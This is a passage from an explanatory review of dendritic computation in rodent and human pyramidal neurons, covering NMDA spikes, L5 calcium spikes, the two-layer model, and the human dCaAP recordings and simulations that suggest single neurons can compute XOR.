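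Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller tested this prediction in 2004 on L5 pyramidal cells in slices of rat cortex. They filled each cell with a dye that brightens when calcium enters, to see which few micrometres of dendrite a stimulus had activated. They placed two stimulating electrodes beside thin dendrites, used each alone and then both together, and compared the response at the soma to both with the sum of the responses to each. Each stimulus usually consisted of two pulses 20 ms apart.

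When the electrodes were 20 to 40 µm apart on one basal branch, weak inputs added linearly. Once the response at the soma passed a threshold averaging 3.3 mV, the two inputs together produced much more than their sum, about 2.6 times as much on the scale the experimenters used to define the threshold. Still stronger inputs added up to less than their sum, mostly because one input alone had already triggered a local spike and the second could add little. The response therefore followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as the inputs grew stronger.

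Inputs to different branches added almost linearly over a wide range of strengths, though very large inputs sometimes produced slightly more than the sum of their separate responses. This pattern held in 14 experiments on 13 neurons. No single function of the total input can reproduce both this pattern and the same-branch results.

A drug that blocks NMDA receptors made same-branch summation linear or sublinear in seven of ten neurons. In the other three, it reduced the extra response by about 80%, and sodium channels may have produced the rest. These results are also evidence against a possible artefact, in which the two electrodes together excited axons that neither could excite alone, because the extra response should then have survived the drug.

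The experiments also measured how close in space and time inputs must be to act as a unit. Inputs interacted strongly only when they were less than about 40 µm apart. Between 45 and 80 µm, the combined response was only about 1.3 times the sum of the individual responses, and even that required larger inputs. Beyond 80 µm, summation was essentially linear. A branch point between the electrodes nearly abolished the effect even when they were 30 to 50 µm apart. Inputs arriving up to 40 ms apart still reinforced each other, though the effect weakened beyond 15 to 25 ms.

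Basal dendrites are often hundreds of micrometres long, so the nonlinear unit seems closer to a short stretch of a branch than to the whole branch. These stretches could lie anywhere along the branch and overlap, which makes it difficult to count the units in a cell. Polsky, Mel and Schiller kept the soma below its firing threshold and never stimulated more than two branches at once, so it remains unclear how separately the units act when the whole cell is active.

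### The calcium spike in layer 5

L5 pyramidal cells have another spike-generating region high on the apical dendrite, hundreds of micrometres from the soma. Voltage-gated calcium channels there produce a spike that is slower and longer than a sodium spike. The spike starts only with strong depolarization, spreads along the thick apical trunk to the soma, and ends as potassium channels restore the resting voltage. It usually lasts long enough to drive several output spikes. The region gets much of its input from other cortical areas, whereas lower dendrites receive more direct sensory input, as Stingl and colleagues describe.

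Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, recorded from up to three points on the same rat cell. Through the electrode farthest from the soma, on average 693 µm away, they injected a brief current shaped like a synaptic input. In one cell, 0.3 nanoamperes (nA) changed the voltage at the soma by only 1.4 mV. They also injected current at the soma, which triggered an output spike that travelled back up the dendrite without setting off a calcium spike. When they injected both currents, 5 ms apart, the dendrite produced a calcium spike and the cell fired a burst.

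All 27 cells tested behaved this way, firing two or three spikes at about 100 per second. The backpropagating spike roughly halved the dendritic current needed for a calcium spike, to an average of 1.1 nA. In the cell just mentioned, the current needed fell from 1.2 to 0.3 nA. In eight cells, this threshold was lowest when the dendritic current began 5 ms after the somatic current. With delays of 10 to 130 ms, it was slightly higher than with no output spike.

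The current in these tests came from an electrode. When Larkum and colleagues instead stimulated axons in layer 1 and paired this with an output spike, they evoked a full calcium spike in only 3 of 10 cells. In the others the calcium spike was small or absent, but low doses of drugs that block inhibition brought it out in all three cells tested. A single inhibitory neuron could prevent the burst. In one pair of cells, its effect was only 0.75 mV at the dendritic electrode and 0.2 mV at the soma, yet it abolished the calcium spike and left the first output spike intact. Stimulating many inhibitory axons could block the calcium spike up to 400 ms later. These results show that L5 cells can turn one spike into a burst, but because inhibition is widespread in a living brain, we can't infer how often this happens there.

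The calcium spike and the local NMDA spikes can work in series. *Synaptic integration in tuft dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* (2009) reports that the finest branches at the top of the cell support NMDA spikes but cannot start calcium spikes. The paper proposes that every fine branch, at the top or bottom of the cell, combines its inputs locally through NMDA channels, and that the results then feed two fixed zones, one generating calcium spikes in the apical dendrite and the other generating sodium spikes near the soma.

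### Dendritic spikes in rat layer 2/3

For years most dendritic recordings came from L5 neurons, whose thick apical dendrites are easier to patch. In 2007, Larkum and colleagues recorded from L2/3 cells in slices from rats four to six weeks old, using a fluorescent dye to guide a second electrode onto the thinner dendrite. Their results are the rodent baseline for the human L2/3 recordings published in 2020.

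Long, steady currents evoked an isolated dendritic spike at threshold in only 3 of 36 cells. Brief currents shaped like synaptic input worked better, with an average threshold of 1.8 nA. When the electrode was more than about 170 µm from the soma, the first spike to appear as the current increased was usually dendritic.

These spikes were small and short. After subtracting the ordinary response to the injected current, Larkum and colleagues found that the spike added an average of 20.7 mV in the dendrite and lasted 2.6 ms at half its height. In the four cells where they could make the comparison, about 12% of the spike's voltage reached the soma. Both sodium and calcium currents contributed. In one experiment, they imaged calcium during an isolated spike and found that its entry into the far dendrite was all-or-none, large when the spike occurred and small when the current fell just short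 of triggering one.

In L2/3 cells, a backpropagating spike also lowered the dendritic threshold, but by about 25%, compared with roughly half in L5. The effect was strongest at a delay of 5 to 10 ms. Dendritic spikes in L2/3 cells added at most one output spike and never produced the bursts of three or more that L5 cells can fire. Larkum and colleagues attribute this to the spikes being brief, because L2/3 dendrites did not sustain the long plateaus that L5 dendrites can. Ledergerber and Larkum (2012), in *The Time Window for Generation of Dendritic Spikes*, compared layers 2/3, 5 and 6 and found that the time window for interaction was widest in L5.

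Rat L2/3 dendrites are excitable but amplify their input fairly modestly. These recordings show no sign of dendritic spikes that get smaller as the input gets stronger.

### The two-layer model

Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel had already turned the idea of separate branches into a formula in 2003:

y = g(Σₖ αₖ s(Σᵢ wᵢₖ xᵢₖ))

Branch k receives inputs xᵢₖ through synapses of strength wᵢₖ and applies a sigmoid s to their weighted sum. The soma multiplies each branch's output by a factor αₖ, which represents that branch's influence, and adds the results. The function g converts the total into a firing rate. If s were linear, the formula would reduce to that of a point neuron.

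Suppose that each active synapse contributes 1 and that

s(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(u − 1.5)))

A branch passes on about 0.08 to the soma when one of its synapses is active and 0.92 when two are. Two active synapses on the same branch therefore give the soma about six times as much input as two on separate branches.

The formula describes an artificial network with one hidden layer. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* describes the dendrites as the hidden layer and the soma and axon as the output layer. This network is more restricted than the usual artificial version, in which every hidden unit can receive every input, with positive or negative weights. A branch receives input only from the axons that happen to contact it, and an excitatory synapse cannot have a negative weight.

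Poirazi, Brannon and Mel derived the model from a simulated pyramidal cell of CA1, a region of the hippocampus, rather than from recordings. Poirazi's *CA1 pyramidal neuron* lists the simulation's components, including two sodium currents, several calcium and potassium currents, and NMDA and GABA receptors. In simulations below the firing threshold, the combined response to pairs of inputs on one thin branch followed a sigmoid curve, while pairs on different branches added linearly. The model therefore treats each long, unbranched end dendrite as one hidden unit, with several dozen in all. *Multiclass Classification by Adaptive Network of Dendritic Neurons with Binary Synapses* notes that the model could then predict the firing rate of the full simulation.

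The simulations came before the 2004 slice experiments and modeled a different type of pyramidal cell, so their agreement with the experiments is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards would be. But predicting a cell's output well does not prove that its branches matter much, because a simple sum of its inputs might predict the output nearly as well.

Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, tested the simple sum on a detailed model of an L2/3 cell. They first varied the ratio of NMDA to AMPA channel strength. With up to 40 neighbouring synapses active one after another, as in a typical slice experiment, the model summed its inputs superlinearly at a ratio of 2 and almost linearly at 1.25. They then gave both versions input meant to resemble that in a living brain, through more than 600 excitatory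 and 200 inhibitory synapses with fluctuating activity. The two versions' responses at the soma became nearly identical apart from a slight offset.

Next they fitted a series of simpler models to the detailed cell's voltage, from a single unit to a hierarchy of 23 units in six layers. A model that filtered the inputs in time, added them linearly and applied one nonlinear function to the total predicted the somatic voltage with more than 90% accuracy. This model is close to a single artificial unit with a memory of recent input. They had clustered inputs that were active together, which favours local spikes, so the test was not set up to hide the branches' effects. Two other cell types gave similar results.

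This weakens the case for explaining a neuron's everyday output mainly by its branches, but it does not contradict the slice experiments. *The kinetics of multibranch integration on the dendritic arbor* explains that scattered inputs may fire the soma without triggering a spike on any branch, while clustered inputs may trigger a local spike in the same cell. The simpler models could also be accurate on average over a long barrage of inputs and still fail on rare patterns in which clustering decides whether the cell fires. And they predicted voltage below the spike threshold, not output spikes.

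The 2003 formula also omits the timing of inputs and their position on the branch. Real branches are sensitive to the order of inputs. Stingl and colleagues describe experiments in which activating a run of neighbouring synapses from the tip of the branch towards the soma produced a stronger response than activating them in the opposite order. Position matters too. Behabadi, Polsky and colleagues (2012), in *Location-Dependent Excitatory Synaptic Interactions in Pyramidal Neuron Dendrites*, start from the fact that the near and far ends of a basal branch have very different spike thresholds, and that signals from them lose different amounts of voltage on the way to the soma.

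In the formula, signals also flow only from the branches to the soma. Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler (2019), in *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits*, found that this assumption fails for the uppermost branches of a simulated CA1 cell, even when inputs are brief and too weak to make the cell fire. Adding feedback from the summed output to the branches explained the responses in most of these branches. L5 cells have a stronger kind of feedback, the backpropagating spike, which halves the threshold for a calcium spike.

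### AND and OR, but not XOR

Excitatory inputs trigger all these events more easily when they arrive together. If two neighbouring inputs can start an NMDA spike together but neither can alone, the branch computes something like AND. If either of two branches can push an already depolarized soma over its threshold, the cell computes something like OR. The L5 calcium spike produces a graded version of AND, in which the cell fires one spike for input near the soma and a burst if the upper dendrite also receives input at nearly the same moment.

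The sigmoid measured in 2004 flattens at the top but does not turn down, so cells with only excitatory synapses and branches of this kind cannot compute XOR. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in Human Layer 2/3 Neurons*, a page by Poirazi's laboratory on dendrites.gr, nevertheless credits the 2003 work with drawing attention to active dendrites' potential to solve XOR. That claim can hold for the two-layer formula if some weights are negative, which in a real cell means inhibitory synapses on the appropriate branches.

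In the L5 recordings, a calcium spike is easier to trigger for a few milliseconds after the cell fires, but its threshold is then slightly raised for about a tenth of a second. An excitatory input that makes the cell fire could therefore slightly weaken the effect of another that arrives during this later period, although inputs that arrive almost together strongly reinforce each other.

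## Calcium spikes recorded in human dendrites

All the dendritic spikes described so far came from rodents. Human L2/3 cells have much longer dendrites than rodent ones, so signals from their upper branches travel further and lose more voltage on the way. Matthew Larkum's group at Humboldt University of Berlin wanted to know whether human dendrites compensate for this loss. They were not looking for XOR. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) report the findings in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*.

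The tissue came from 30 patients, 27 with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. The epilepsy patients were 15 to 54 years old and all took antiepileptic drugs, 19 of them two or three at once. The tissue came from outside the seizure focus or the tumour, so Gidon and colleagues presumed it was healthy. They cut slices 300 to 350 µm thick, as close to perpendicular to the brain's surface as they could. Apical dendrites run towards that surface, so a perpendicular cut is the least likely to sever them.

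### Two electrodes on one human cell

Gidon and colleagues placed one patch electrode on the soma and another on the apical dendrite of the same cell. They recorded from 52 dendrites in all.

Human L2/3 dendrites are so thin that recording from them requires a very fine pipette, and current passes less easily between such a pipette and the cell. This access resistance was 40 to 200 megaohms at the dendrite, compared with 12 to 20 at the soma. Current flowing through the resistance adds a voltage to the recording that doesn't come from the neuron's membrane. For example, 260 picoamperes (pA, thousandths of a nanoampere) flowing through 100 megaohms adds 26 mV. Gidon and colleagues monitored the resistance throughout and compensated for it. For the measurements of voltage loss, they also calculated and removed the remaining error.

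In the human dendrites, a steady voltage fell to 37% of its starting value over 195 µm when traveling toward the soma and over 475 µm when traveling away from it. In rat L2/3 cells, these distances were 302 and 556 µm. A steady voltage starting 400 µm from the soma would therefore arrive there at about 13% of its original size in a human cell and 27% in a rat cell. Many human dendrites are much longer than 400 µm. The somata lay about 850 µm below the surface on average, and their apical dendrites extended into layer 1.

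Output spikes also faded as they travelled back up the dendrite, with a length constant of 290 µm. Gidon and colleagues filled cells with a calcium-sensitive dye to follow the spikes into branches too fine for an electrode. Ten output spikes at 50 per second produced no calcium signal in the far apical dendrite. At 200 per second, the signal covered most of the dendrite but was weak in the outermost branches. The upper dendrite and the soma of these cells would have little influence on each other if the dendrite could not generate its own spikes.

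### A spike that starts in the dendrite

To look for such spikes, Gidon and colleagues injected a step of steady current into the dendrite. When the electrode was close to the soma, 170 µm away on average, enough current made the soma fire, and the spike then spread back to the dendrite. When the electrode was farther out, 323 µm on average, the current often set off spikes in the dendrite itself. Gidon and colleagues named these spikes dendritic calcium action potentials, or dCaAPs.

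At threshold, dCaAPs averaged 43.8 mV in height and 4.4 ms in width. Across dendrites, heights ranged from 13 to 67 mV and widths from 2.6 to 8.0 ms. The events were typically wider than backpropagating spikes and rose slowly, without the sharp kink at the start that can mark a spike arriving from elsewhere. They were also far briefer than the calcium plateaus of rodent L5 dendrites. Gidon and colleagues never saw such plateaus in these cells.

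In 27 of 39 cells, the current step produced a train of dCaAPs, at an average of 4.6 per second. The other 12 cells produced a single dCaAP just after the current began. Four cells started with a burst of three or more dCaAPs, at 28 to 73 per second. In rat L2/3 cells, similar currents had rarely evoked isolated dendritic spikes, and then only a single spike at the start of the current.

Several observations rule out the possibility that dCaAPs are the remains of spikes that began at the soma. Backpropagating spikes get smaller with distance from the soma, but the height of dCaAPs was unrelated to distance (r² = 0.0009). In recordings where both the dendrite and the soma fired, the dCaAP came before the output spike. Gidon and colleagues also triggered a backpropagating spike and a dCaAP so that they met in the dendrite, and the two voltages added together. They saw no sign of the cancellation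 between colliding spikes that helped the model neurons of Fromherz and Gaede compute XOR.

Gidon and colleagues used drugs to help identify the current behind the spikes. The sodium-channel blocker tetrodotoxin (TTX) did not stop dCaAPs in any of four cells. Some sodium channels resist TTX, so in one experiment they also replaced the sodium in the surrounding fluid with a larger ion, and the dCaAPs persisted. Cadmium, which blocks voltage-gated calcium channels, abolished dCaAPs in all five cells tested. The dCaAPs returned in the three cells they could follow for more than 20 minutes after washing out the cadmium, so those cells had not died.

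These numbers are small, but the effects were all-or-nothing and the results from the two drugs were consistent. The results show that dCaAPs need calcium channels but not sodium channels. Cadmium blocks many types of calcium channel, so the experiment does not show which type is responsible.

### Stronger current, smaller spike

A dCaAP was largest at rheobase, the smallest steady current that triggers one, and shrank as the current increased, unlike an output spike, which is all-or-none.

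In one clear example, the dendritic electrode was 417 µm from the soma. Current steps of 260 and 275 pA triggered large dCaAPs, and the soma fired one or two output spikes. Smaller steps did not make the soma fire. Neither did larger steps, because the larger steps produced dCaAPs that were too small. When Gidon and colleagues injected a similar range of currents into the soma of the same cell, more current produced more output spikes, so the strong dendritic current had not damaged or exhausted the cell's ability to fire.

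To measure the relationship across cells, they took 12 dendrites and recorded the height of the first dCaAP at each strength of current. They divided each current by that dendrite's own rheobase, which put sensitive and insensitive dendrites on the same scale, and fitted a decaying exponential. The average decay constant was 0.39 rheobase units. With I for the injected current and I_rhe for the rheobase, the average curve is

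amplitude / maximum = e^(−(I/I_rhe − 1)/0.39) for I ≥ I_rhe

and zero for any smaller current. Applied to a dCaAP of average height, it gives these values:

| Current, in multiples of rheobase | Share of maximum | Height of a 44 mV dCaAP |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.0 | 0 | no spike |
| 1.0 | 100% | 44 mV |
| 1.1 | 77% | 34 mV |
| 1.2 | 60% | 26 mV |
| 1.5 | 28% | 12 mV |
| 2.0 | 8% | 3 mV |

The dendritic spike loses half its height when the current is 27% above threshold. Gidon and colleagues also fitted the same kind of curve to output spikes evoked from the soma and got a constant of 82, which means that a spike at twice the threshold current still has 99% of its full height.

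The drop is also much larger than the spikes' normal variability. Near threshold, the standard deviation of dCaAP height was about 12% of the mean, while the height fell to 60% at 1.2 times rheobase. But the threshold and the steepness of the decline both varied between dendrites, so the table, which is based on a single constant, describes an average dendrite and would be a poor guide to any particular one.

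This is a non-monotonic response, the kind a unit needs to compute XOR from excitation alone. Gidon and colleagues contrast it with NMDA spikes and the calcium spikes of L5 cells, which both grow with stronger stimulation. The curve describes only the spike, because a stronger current still depolarizes the dendrite more, with a smaller spike on top.

A lower spike could still have the same effect on the soma if it lasted longer, and dCaAPs did get wider as the current increased. Gidon and colleagues therefore multiplied height by width for the same 12 dendrites to roughly measure the area under the spike. The product also fell with stronger current, so the extra width only partly made up for the lost height.

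Long, steady current steps are unlike synaptic input, and the shrinkage might depend on holding the voltage up for so long. Gidon and colleagues also tried a current that rose with a time constant of 20 ms and decayed with one of 80 ms, to imitate a volley of synaptic input. In the cell they show, injected 260 µm from the soma, stronger versions of this pulse again produced smaller dCaAPs, and the strongest ones no longer made the soma fire. A much shorter pulse, with time constants of 2 and 8 ms, could also trigger a dCaAP followed by an output spike. These experiments make it unlikely that dCaAPs are a product of long steps. But the curve was fitted to responses to steps, so its constant of 0.39 may not apply to brief inputs.

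The recordings do not show why the spike shrinks. Gidon and colleagues reproduced the effect in a computer model with a particular combination of calcium and potassium channels, but they did not test that combination in the tissue.

### What reached the soma

A dCaAP affects other neurons only if it changes when the cell fires. In 17 of 37 cells, dCaAPs triggered output spikes, and Gidon and colleagues called these events "coupled". In the other 20, the dCaAPs stayed in the dendrite and the soma did not fire.

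This is unsurprising because voltage decays along the dendrite. The electrodes that recorded uncoupled dCaAPs were 335 µm from the soma on average. Over that distance, a steady 44 mV would shrink to about 8 mV, too little to make a resting cell fire without other input, and a brief spike would shrink further. The electrodes in coupled cells were somewhat closer, at 265 µm, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so distance may not be the whole explanation.

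When a coupled dCaAP made the cell fire, it always triggered a single output spike rather than a burst like those in L5 cells. Some output spikes followed immediately, but in 11 of the 17 coupled cells they could come 22 to 117 ms after the dCaAP, with an average delay of 54 ms. A dCaAP lasts only a few milliseconds, so the delayed spikes cannot result simply from its peak arriving at the soma. Most dendrites that produced delayed spikes also produced immediate ones, and Gidon and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on recent activity or input.

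The reduction in output was rarer than the shrinking of the dCaAP. In four of the twelve cells whose dCaAPs were both coupled and repetitive, stronger current into the dendrite made the soma fire less. Quanta Magazine reported that more dendritic stimulation lowers a neuron's firing, which is accurate for those four cells but not for the group as a whole.

The response curve and the reduced output were also measured in different cells. Gidon and colleagues measured the curve in 12 dendrites with uncoupled dCaAPs, which did not make the soma fire, so no output spike triggered by the dCaAP could travel back and distort the measurement. The 0.39 constant therefore describes dendrites of this kind, while the evidence that the shrinkage can lower a cell's output comes from four other cells. The recordings support the claim that a dendrite's response is non-monotonic much more strongly than they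 support the same claim about a neuron's output.

### Patients, slices and injected current

Human slices come from patients, so the disease or its treatment could have produced the spikes. Gidon and colleagues also found dCaAPs in four cells from the three tumour patients, which makes epilepsy or antiepileptic drugs a less likely explanation. Four cells are enough to show that the spikes occur in such tissue, but too few to compare how steeply they shrink with stronger input.

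Other work on resected tissue is fairly reassuring about the cells' basic properties. In *Clinical parameters affect the structure and function of superficial pyramidal neurons*, Lenz, Kruse and colleagues (2024) compared cells from four epilepsy patients on antiepileptic drugs with cells from three tumour patients on steroids. They found no significant difference in resting potential, input resistance, firing rate or excitatory synaptic currents. With seven patients, they could have missed a moderate effect. They also recorded only from the soma, so they could not have seen a change in dendritic spikes.

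In *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types*, Moradi Chameh, Falby and colleagues (2023) review several decades of such comparisons and conclude that most intrinsic properties look normal in tissue from epilepsy patients. They consider tumour tissue the best available control because brain tissue collected after death is often in too poor a condition, but differences in medication, brain region and individual patients remain. They also report exceptions. Cells from the frontal cortex of patients with a developmental malformation fired more bursts than cells from the temporal lobe region that surgeons remove to reach a deeper seizure focus.

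It is also unclear which human L2/3 pyramidal neurons produce dCaAPs. Peng and Mittermaier describe recordings from more than 1,400 of these neurons, which fell into four electrical types with different dendritic shapes and connections. They write that nobody yet knows whether the special features reported in human neurons, including dCaAPs, are common to all these cells or belong to a subpopulation. Gidon and colleagues chose their cells at random, but a sample of a few dozen could easily misrepresent how common dCaAPs are. Later recordings from the same class of human cell, reported in *High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons* (2022), showed dendritic spikes that depend on sodium channels.

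Slices also cannot show how often dCaAPs occur in a working brain, where thousands of synapses keep the voltage fluctuating. In a news item reposted by ECN Berlin, a Berlin neuroscience network, Larkum said that this information was missing. He added that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, so the difference from rats might mean either that human dendrites are unusually complex or that rodent ones are unusually simple.

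The most important limit for XOR is that Gidon and colleagues varied the strength of a single current, injected through an electrode at one point, whereas XOR needs two separate inputs. If two groups of synapses each supplied the rheobase current, and the currents added fully, the total would be twice rheobase and the average dCaAP would fall to 8% of its maximum. But synaptic current weakens as the dendrite depolarizes, so two groups on the same stretch of dendrite may deliver much less than twice the current of one. If the total were only 1.2 times rheobase, the dCaAP would keep 60% of its height, and the response to both inputs would be hard to distinguish from the response to one.

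Synaptic input is also scattered over the dendrite and irregular in time. Li, Sun and Zang simulated such input in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (2026) and noted that it was unclear whether the response measured with controlled currents would still occur under these conditions. Gidon and colleagues combined two synaptic pathways only in a computer model.

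## From the recordings to XOR in computer models

The evidence that a human dendrite can compute XOR comes from a simulation. Gidon and colleagues built their measured response curve into a model neuron and gave it two groups of excitatory synapses. They then compared the model's dendritic spikes when one group was active and when both were.

### A spike written as a formula

The model uses the traced shape of an L2/3 pyramidal cell, divided into compartments of at most 30 µm. It has 101 sections of basal dendrite, 81 of apical dendrite and an axon 1 mm long. The soma has sodium and potassium channels, so it can fire. The dendrites are passive except for one apical compartment, 550 µm from the soma, which produces the dCaAPs. The model's input resistance at the soma was 39 megaohms, close to the 41 measured in the tissue.

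The special compartment contains no calcium channels. When its voltage crosses −36 mV, the program adds a current with a fixed time course:

I = −w × K(v) × (A − B)

The minus sign means that the current flows inwards and depolarizes the dendrite. A and B are sigmoid functions of time. A switches on over a few milliseconds at the start of the event, and B switches on 21 ms later and cancels it, which leaves a single pulse. The constant w sets the size of the pulse, and a value of 1.6 gives a spike of about 50 mV at threshold. The compartment then cannot produce another spike for 200 ms, which limits it to five per second, compared with an average of 4.6 in the recordings.

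The factor K(v) makes the spike shrink:

K(v) = e^(−F(v − v_th)/τ_K)

Here v is the voltage in the dendrite, v_th is the threshold of −36 mV, and τ_K is 0.3. F is 1 divided by the distance from rest to threshold. With a resting potential of −75 mV, that distance is 39 mV, so F is 1/39 per millivolt and the formula simplifies to

K(v) = e^(−(v + 36)/11.7)

At −26 mV, for example, which is 10 mV above threshold, the exponent is −10/11.7, or −0.85, and K is about 0.43. The current has lost more than half its strength, and each further 8 mV halves it.

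| Voltage in the dendrite | K |
|---|---|
| −36 mV (threshold) | 1.00 |
| −31 mV | 0.65 |
| −26 mV | 0.43 |
| −16 mV | 0.18 |
| −6 mV | 0.08 |

The measured curve related the spike's height to the injected current, whereas K depends on voltage. In a passive dendrite, however, a steady current changes the voltage in proportion to its strength. If the rheobase current raises the voltage by 39 mV, a current I raises it by 39 × I/I_rhe, and substituting this into the formula gives

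K = e^(−(I/I_rhe − 1)/0.3)

K is the curve fitted to the recordings, but with a constant of 0.3 instead of the average of 0.39, so the model dendrite is a little more selective than the average recorded one. At twice the rheobase current, K is 4%, compared with 8% for the curve with the average constant.

The simulation tests whether the model neuron can use the curve when its synaptic input is scattered and fluctuating. It isn't evidence that dCaAPs shrink, because the shrinkage is built into the model.

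### Two pathways on one dendrite

Gidon and colleagues called the two groups of synapses pathways X and Y. Each has 25 synapses with AMPA and NMDA channels, scattered over the same region of the apical dendrite. When a pathway is on, each of its synapses is active 20 times a second, for a total of 500 inputs per second. Another 100 synapses, spread over the whole cell, provide background activity.

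| X | Y | Inhibition | Response in the dendrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | no dCaAP |
| on | off | off | large dCaAPs |
| off | on | off | large dCaAPs |
| on | on | off | small dCaAPs |
| on | on | on | large dCaAPs |

The first four rows match XOR if a large dCaAP counts as 1 and a small one as 0. One pathway alone depolarizes the dendrite enough to trigger a spike while K is still high, but both together hold it well above threshold, where K is low. The recordings left open whether two groups of synapses on the same stretch of dendrite could suppress the spike, since together they deliver less than twice the current of one group. In the model, they deliver enough current to suppress it.

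In the last row, Gidon and colleagues added 20 inhibitory synapses to the same region. These synapses have a reversal potential of −75 mV, so they pull the voltage down towards the threshold, where K is higher. For instance, if both pathways held the dendrite at −16 mV and inhibition lowered it to −31 mV, K would rise from 0.18 to 0.65. Inhibition usually makes a neuron less excitable, but here it restores the spike. Much stronger inhibition would keep the dendrite below −36 mV and prevent the spike.

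It also means the dendrite computes XOR only at some levels of inhibition, because its output for two active inputs changes from 0 to 1 when the inhibitory synapses are active.

The strength of the pathways matters just as much. In a master's thesis from Poirazi's laboratory, *Anti-coincidence detection in the dendrites of human layer 2/3 neocortical neurons*, Soursou (2019) used an earlier version of the model to look for other logical functions. The model computed XOR with 120 synapses in each pathway and AND with 60. These results fit a neuron that responds to 120 active synapses but not to 60 or 240.

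Soursou found these values by trial and error. The thesis also prints identical tables for two positions of the spike mechanism, although its text describes different numbers for them, so the exact values are doubtful. The pattern follows from any curve that rises and then falls. A dendrite with dCaAPs computes XOR only at some input strengths. If every input were half as strong, the same dendrite could compute AND.

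Later papers do not always make clear that this was a simulation. Even the 2020 abstract describes dCaAPs as enabling the dendrites of individual human neurons to separate such inputs, which reads like an observation. *Drawing Inspiration from Biological Dendrites to Empower Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) more precisely places the XOR result in biophysical models. But *Ovonic switches enable energy-efficient dendrite-like computing* (2025), which describes an electronic imitation of the dendrite and its inhibitory input, marks part of the truth table as demonstrated in biological neurons.

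### From the dendrite to the soma

In the simulation just described, the height of a spike in the dendrite represents the answer to the XOR problem. Other neurons receive only the cell's output spikes, so the neuron as a whole computes XOR only if it fires when one pathway is active but not when both are.

A dCaAP 550 µm from the soma is unlikely to make the cell fire by itself. With the length constant of 195 µm measured in the tissue, even a steady 50 mV would shrink to about 3 mV by the time it reached the soma. Gidon and colleagues do not claim that a dCaAP can fire the cell alone. They draw the neuron as a small network of logical operators, in which the part of the apical dendrite with dCaAPs computes XOR, the basal and uppermost branches compute AND through NMDA spikes, and the soma combines its inputs by AND or OR. In their worked example the soma computes OR, so it fires when either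 or both of its inputs are active.

This scheme adds a non-monotonic unit to the two-layer model of 2003. A cell that worked this way could compute, for example, "X or Y but not both, or A and B together", with X and Y on the apical dendrite and A and B on a basal branch. The scheme is a proposal, and Gidon and colleagues did not simulate a cell with all its parts working at once.

They did run a separate simulation to find out how dCaAPs affect the soma. For this they moved the spike-producing compartment to 287 µm from the soma, raised w from 1.6 to 4 so that the spike reached about 60 mV, and used 35 synapses per pathway. The soma then fired at these rates:

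| Active synapses | Output spikes per second |
|---|---|
| Pathway X | 1.7 |
| Pathways X and Y | 0.54 |
| X and Y, with inhibition far out on the apical dendrite | 1.5 |
| Pathway X, with inhibition on the basal dendrites | 0.25 |

Turning on the second excitatory pathway reduced firing by about two thirds. Adding excitatory input cannot lower the output of a neuron with only excitatory synapses and monotonic branches. But the cell still fired about once every two seconds (0.54 spikes per second), compared with once every 0.6 seconds for one pathway, so another neuron would have to sum spikes over several seconds to tell the two cases apart.

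The two kinds of inhibition had opposite effects on the neuron's output. Inhibitory synapses at least 700 µm from the soma restored the dCaAPs and with them most of the output. Inhibition on the basal dendrites left the dCaAPs at full size, so an electrode in the dendrite would still record a clear 1. But it stopped most of them from making the soma fire, so the rest of the brain would receive almost no signal.

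*Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka, 2024), by an outside group, measured how much of the XOR signal reaches the output of the 2020 model. The group needed a realistic example of two causes that act only in combination, and XOR is the standard case. They ran the model for 100 simulated seconds, changing the inputs every 250 ms, and calculated the mutual information between inputs and output, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a perfect XOR gate with random inputs, either input alone gives 0 bits and the pair gives 1 bit.

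Neither input alone gave any detectable information about the dendrite's spikes. Together, the two inputs gave 0.46 bits when the spike mechanism was at 550 µm and 0.56 bits when it was at 287 µm, so the dendrite behaved like a noisy XOR gate. The link from the dendrite to the soma was much weaker, at 0.04 bits. The soma's output still followed the XOR pattern, but Kořenek and colleagues describe it as less accurate because transmission from the dendrite was noisy.

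Low firing rates probably explain much of this loss. A cell that fires 1.7 times per second produces, on average, fewer than one spike in two windows of 250 ms, so most windows contain no spikes even when the correct answer is 1. The soma might convey the answer better over longer periods if the inputs stayed constant for that long.

### Which channels could make the spike shrink?

The formula for K(v) describes the shrinkage but doesn't explain it. In a second model, Gidon and colleagues tried to reproduce dCaAPs using known types of ion channel. This model is a single compartment with no branches, synapses or soma. It contains a leak, calcium channels that open at high voltages, a pump that removes calcium from the cell, and BK-like potassium channels, which open in response to depolarization and to calcium inside the cell.

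The model produced spikes with the height, width and slow rise of the recorded ones, and the spikes got smaller as the injected current increased. This is probably because a stronger current keeps the membrane more depolarized between spikes, so more calcium enters and more potassium channels stay open. The resulting larger outward current opposes the next spike.

Two results from the model support this explanation. Gidon and colleagues could not reproduce the shrinkage unless the potassium channels responded to both voltage and calcium. When they slowed the pump, so that calcium stayed in the cell longer, the spikes shrank more steeply as the current increased. A faster pump had the opposite effect.

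Zador and colleagues assumed a similar pairing of channels in their "cold spot". Blömer, Giacalone and colleagues (2024) later studied such a pairing in the apical dendrites of mouse L5 cells, in *Kinetics and functional consequences of BK channels activation by N-type Ca2+ channels*. In these dendrites, calcium entering through one type of voltage-gated channel activates BK channels. This finding makes the mechanism more plausible for a cortical dendrite, although the species and layer are different.

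The mechanism is still only a possible explanation for human L2/3 cells. Gidon and colleagues based the model's calcium channels on studies of neocortical pyramidal cells, its BK channels on studies of Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, and its pump on studies of cells in the thalamus. They adjusted the time constants of the BK channels until the spikes had the right shape. Human neurons express BK channels, but the 2020 experiments did not establish whether the recorded dendrites have enough of them in the right places.

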